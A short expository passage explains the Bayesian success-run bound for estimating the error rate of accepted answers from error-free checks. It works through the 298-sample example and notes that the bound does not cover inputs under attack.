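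Such counts need enough labelled cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a result called the Bayesian success-run bound. In its standard form, it assumes that every error rate is equally likely beforehand. If a tester then finds no errors among n accepted answers, the probability that the true error rate is below e is

1 − (1 − e)^(n + 1)

To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong, a tester must check 298 accepted answers and find no errors. This result applies only to inputs like those tested, so the test doesn't measure the error rate under attack.
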